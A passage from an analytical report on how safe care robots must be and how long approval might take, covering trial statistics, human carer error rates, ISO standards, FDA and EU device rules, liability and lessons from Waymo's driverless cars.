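(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05

n ≈ 30,000

That is 300 shifts of 100 actions, so ten robots working one shift a day could finish in a month. Running that many trials is easier than completing them all without a failure. A robot that failed once in 50,000 actions, five times better than the target, would have only a 55% chance of passing. If the company allowed one failure, it would need about 47,000 trials.

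Experiments on people have been far smaller. The largest dressing study included 510 attempts. Even if every one had succeeded, that would have shown only that the robot failed less often than about once in 170 attempts.

Software updates make this harder. Retraining a robot after 20,000 successful trials changes it somewhat, and it is not obvious how many of those trials still count.

### Where the calculation misleads

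The formula holds only if failures are spread evenly, but they usually cluster. Suppose a robot works perfectly on nine shifts out of ten, and on the tenth it fails at 10% of its actions because the laundry sent an unfamiliar nightdress. Its average success rate is still 99%, but about 90% of its shifts pass without a failure, rather than the 37% the formula gives, and the bad shift has about ten failures. A manager could cope with this if staff noticed the problem after the first failure and switched the robot off.

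Trials are also weaker evidence of safety when they are repeated on the same few people. Thirty thousand trials on five cooperative volunteers are weak evidence that a robot can safely handle a resident with paratonia, whose muscles tighten when somebody moves their limbs. A good test needs many different people, including those who are hardest to handle.

Many failures are harmless, too. A robot that can't get a sock on has failed, but nobody is hurt if it stops and calls a carer. Suppose it fails at 1% of its actions, notices nine failures out of ten in time to stop safely, and hurts someone in a tenth of the rest:

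0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This robot succeeds in only 99% of its actions, but it harms someone just once in 10,000. It would call for help about once a shift, which a care home could probably tolerate. For the first care robots, stopping at the right time may therefore matter more than succeeding more often.

Stopping is much less safe in the middle of a lift, so the robot has to detect most problems before it starts lifting.

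### How often people fail

Human carers also make mistakes, and their error rates vary widely between tasks. *Prevalence and nature of medication administration errors in health care settings* (Keers, Williams and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies in which observers watched staff give out medicines. The median error rate was 8% of doses, not counting doses given at the wrong time. A robot could match that with a success rate far below 99.99%, provided its errors were no more dangerous than people's. The same is true of inserting a cannula, where people fail on about 30% of first attempts.

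Moving people is different because they can fall. Bouldin and colleagues (2013), in *Falls among adult patients hospitalized in the United States*, found 3.56 falls per 1,000 patient-days, about a quarter of which caused an injury. On a ward of 30 patients, that is about one fall every nine days and one injury every five weeks.

Those figures count falls per day rather than per move, so comparing them with a robot's injury rate takes some guesswork. Suppose staff help each patient to move five times a day. Even if every injury happened during one of those moves, staff would injure someone once in about 5,400 moves. But patients often fall when they get up alone. If only a tenth of the injuries happened while staff were helping, the rate would be about one in 54,000 moves.

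A target of one harmful failure in 10,000 could therefore be better or worse than human performance, but it would not feel very safe in a care home. A robot that helped people move or use the toilet 35 times a day, like the carers in Kato and colleagues' study, would hurt someone about every 286 days. A home with five such robots would have an injury about every two months.

However, lifting injures carers as well as patients, so a robot that lifts patients as safely as a person does would be safer overall. Regulators and families may still demand that a robot be much safer than the person it replaces.

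### The standards for care robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards that companies use to design safe products. Following them is generally voluntary, but regulators, insurers and buyers often look for compliance. Three ISO projects are relevant to care robots, but as of June 2026 each was unfinished or out of date.

| ISO project | What it covers | Status in June 2026 |
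|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; the revision covers service robots more broadly | 2014 edition in force, final draft of its replacement awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots in industrial workplaces that must actively balance | Committee reviewing a draft |
| ISO 15066-1 | Data on how much force people can tolerate from machines | Begun in June 2025 |

The standard in force is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry people, and it allows for physical contact. But when ISO published it, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on the pain or injury a collision causes, so an engineer could follow the standard and still not know how hard a robot may press on an 85-year-old's forearm. ISO's *Collaborative Safety*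 project is meant to supply these limits.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is due to replace the 2014 edition. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 but had not published it eleven months later. According to the German abstract of an earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), that draft contains no requirements for transporting people. The drafters may have been thinking of vehicles, but the omission might also apply to a robot that carries a resident from bed to chair.

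Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot changes what a person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot does next. This happens often in care. If a robot pulls a sleeve too fast, for example, the person's arm stiffens and becomes harder to dress. Lee says the revised standard recognises such hazards but has no binding criteria or test methods for them. He also complains that the working groups don't systematically include older people, the main intended users.

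His criticism is fair as far as binding rules go. ISO (2020) does give companies some guidance in a separate technical report on safety test methods for personal care robots. Following it is optional, though, and tests designed for the robots of 2020 may not reveal much about robots that learn their movements from data.

Humanoids that balance on two legs can also fall when they lose power. An IEEE (2025) study group called stability the critical bottleneck for humanoid standards. ISO is developing a standard to address this, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1). Work began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group. On that timeline, the standard would be published in about mid-2028. However, it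 will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover medical or household robots, so a two-legged robot in a nursing home would still have no standard written for it.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards for testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry is trying to get humanoids into regular use at the same time, so companies may deploy many robots before the standards exist.

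Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while few deal with standards. There is also little experience to base standards on. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, and most current applications are specialised and often need a remote operator, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

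### When a robot becomes a medical device

Both editions of ISO 13482 exclude medical robots, which come under separate and stricter law. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A humanoid intended only to carry towels could therefore become a medical device if its maker also intended it to draw blood.

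The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. The table shows how its existing categories would probably apply to a robot.

| Task | Probable status in the US |
|---|---|
| Carrying meals, linen or supplies | Not a medical device |
| Helping with washing for comfort or convenience | Unclear, and depends on what the maker claims |
| Helping disabled people eat or dress, for medical purposes | Class I (low risk) |
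| Lifting patients with electric power | Class II (moderate risk) |
| Drawing blood or inserting a cannula | Class II or higher |

Makers of simple eating aids and electric patient lifts can generally sell them without prior FDA review. A robot whose software determines how to lift someone is unlikely to be exempt, because the exemption doesn't cover devices that work in a fundamentally different way.

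The company would then have two main routes. It could argue that its robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a claim the FDA aims to decide within 90 days. If nothing similar exists, it could ask the FDA to create a new category, which the agency aims to decide within 150 days. These goals exclude the time the company spends answering questions, so the second route often takes about a year. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which the FDA aims to decide within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel.

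The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a wider definition of a medical device, which includes products that compensate for an injury or disability. That could easily cover a feeding arm or a robot that helps a paralysed person out of bed. Makers can certify most low-risk devices themselves. For riskier ones, they need a certificate from an independent organisation called a notified body, and getting one commonly takes more than a year.

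Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humanoid robots in the operating room* that the risk categories in the EU's AI Act also depend on a robot's intended use rather than its shape. A humanoid that only cleans would generally avoid the high-risk category, but one that handles sterile instruments or works close to patients would need formal risk management, documentation and human oversight.

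None of these reviews would delay care robots by a decade. Collecting evidence is the slow part, especially from frail people, many of whom can't consent to a trial themselves. If a company spent two years on trials and one on the review, it would get approval for one task about three years after it had a reliable robot. A general-purpose robot might do thirty tasks, and a cautious company would seek approval for a few at a time, starting with those where the robot can stop safely.

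A robot that learns may keep changing after it is approved. The FDA lets a maker describe planned software changes in advance and then make them without a new application. A maker could use this process to gradually improve a robot's ability to find veins, but not to add lifting to a robot approved only for feeding.

### Who would be liable

Suppose an approved robot drops a resident, who breaks a hip. If a motor failed or the software misjudged the resident's balance, the resident would have a claim against the maker. If staff had ignored the weight limit, the care home might be responsible. This is one reason BSI, the British standards body, tells makers of personal care robots to give clear warnings about maximum weight. If a remote operator was guiding the robot, the operator's employer could also be liable.

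It could be very hard to tell these cases apart. A robot controlled by a large learned model may make a bad movement in an unusual situation without having any identifiable faulty part. The EU has tried to deal with this in its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and it lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

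In the United States, the route to market also affects liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that went through full premarket approval. Makers mostly lack this protection if their device took the easier route of comparison with an older device. A company might therefore accept a slower review of its lifting robot to face fewer lawsuits.

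Kernbach and colleagues favour supervised autonomy for early humanoids, with an identifiable person accountable for what the robot does. This simplifies liability but saves less labour, because a nurse who is legally answerable for six robots will want to watch them. The nurse may also reasonably refuse responsibility for a movement that took half a second.

### What self-driving cars suggest about the wait

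Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a robot that had to become safe around the public. Google's project, now Waymo, began driving on public roads in 2009. Eleven years later, in October 2020, it opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Weekly rides then grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

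The safety record is now impressive. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer. It is possible to work backwards to the number of crashes that did happen:

841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026 expected with human drivers

1,026 − 841 = 185 with Waymo

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 55. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected. So even after 270 million miles, the estimate for the worst crashes is based on very few events.

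An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found a broadly similar result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used reports of Waymo's crashes to count those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A care robot with an excellent record in one chain of homes might likewise do less well in another, where the rooms are smaller or the residents more confused.

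On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt near the construction site and no cars collided. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had now halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

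The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways. The regulator also acted on a pattern of behaviour before it had injured anyone, and care regulators could do the same. If a robot repeatedly started to lift residents who were attached to a drip, an inspector would act before anyone suffered a torn vein, however good the robot's average safety record was.

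Care robots most resemble self-driving cars in their difficulty with rare events. Both can handle ordinary days long before they can handle a closed road or a resident having a seizure, and companies find many of the rare cases only by operating at scale. Showing that a robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one in a million moves would take about 3 million moves without such an injury. A thousand robots making 35 moves a day could do that in under three months, but no regulator would let a thousand robots start without evidence. Waymo dealt with this problem by putting a trained person behind the wheel for years. The equivalent in care is to have a carer stand beside the robot, ready to stop it, but the carer could do the job alone in the same time.

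In other ways, care robots could take less time to develop than self-driving cars. A care robot can begin with laundry and leave anything difficult to staff in the building, whereas a car has to handle everything it meets on a journey. Engineers working on self-driving cars in 2009 also had no AI models comparable to today's.

But cars were already mature machines in 2009, with brakes and steering that lasted for years, and robot hands are nowhere near that stage. A self-driving car can also treat any contact with a person as an error, while a care robot has to touch people all day with the right amount of force. And road safety researchers can compare Waymo with large databases of human crashes per mile, but hospitals seldom record how many times staff moved someone safely. Somebody would have to collect that baseline before anyone could show that a robot does better.

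The eleven years to a limited service therefore give reason to doubt that robots will go from a convincing demonstration to lifting frail people in two or three years. This isn't a forecast. The wait would start from a good demonstration of the whole task, and it isn't clear that there has been one yet of a robot lifting real patients without an operator.

### Bringing humanoids into operating rooms in stages

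Kernbach and colleagues, who include the cardiologist Eric Topol, have set out how humanoids might enter one of the least forgiving parts of a hospital. A robot would have to pass each step before it went on to the next:

1. Laboratory tests of single skills, such as grasping and handing over an object.
2. Tests of whether those skills carry over to new settings, in simulation and in places such as private homes and care homes.
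3. Rehearsals in a realistic operating room without a patient, which score separately whether the robot understood an instruction and whether it carried it out.
4. Low-risk work in real operating rooms, such as cleaning and preparing the room between operations.
5. Work now done by circulating nurses, who fetch supplies and manage equipment, and scrub nurses, who pass instruments.

Surgery stays out of scope until the robots have succeeded at every earlier step. Staff must always be able to override the robot. It must also keep a log that investigators can check and have a safe state to return to when something goes wrong. Each nurse would supervise several robots, much as an anaesthesiologist in the United States oversees nurse anaesthetists in several rooms.

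The order is sensible, and it would let hospitals gather evidence while the robots do useful work. Kernbach and colleagues accept that wheeled robots may be the better choice at first, that humanoids still fall often, and that a fall in a crowded operating room could be disastrous. In the clinical studies so far, people controlled the humanoids remotely, including one that squeezed the right volume of air into a mask up to 93.3% of the time.

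The proposal has no dates and leaves the safety thresholds to be defined later, although they would largely determine how long the process takes. If the threshold for passing instruments were 99%, a robot might reach it within a few years. At 99.99%, the hospital would need those 30,000 trials without a failure, and might have to repeat them for each new kind of operation.

The second step is the most doubtful. Kernbach and colleagues treat homes and elderly care as a lower-stakes place to practise before the operating theatre. They cite at least 12 studies in these settings, but the studies covered everyday support, conversation and exercise under supervision. Fetching a blanket for a resident is certainly safer than handing over a scalpel, but lifting the resident is not obviously safer. A fall can kill a frail person, and a care home at night has far fewer people in the room to notice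 a mistake than an operating theatre.
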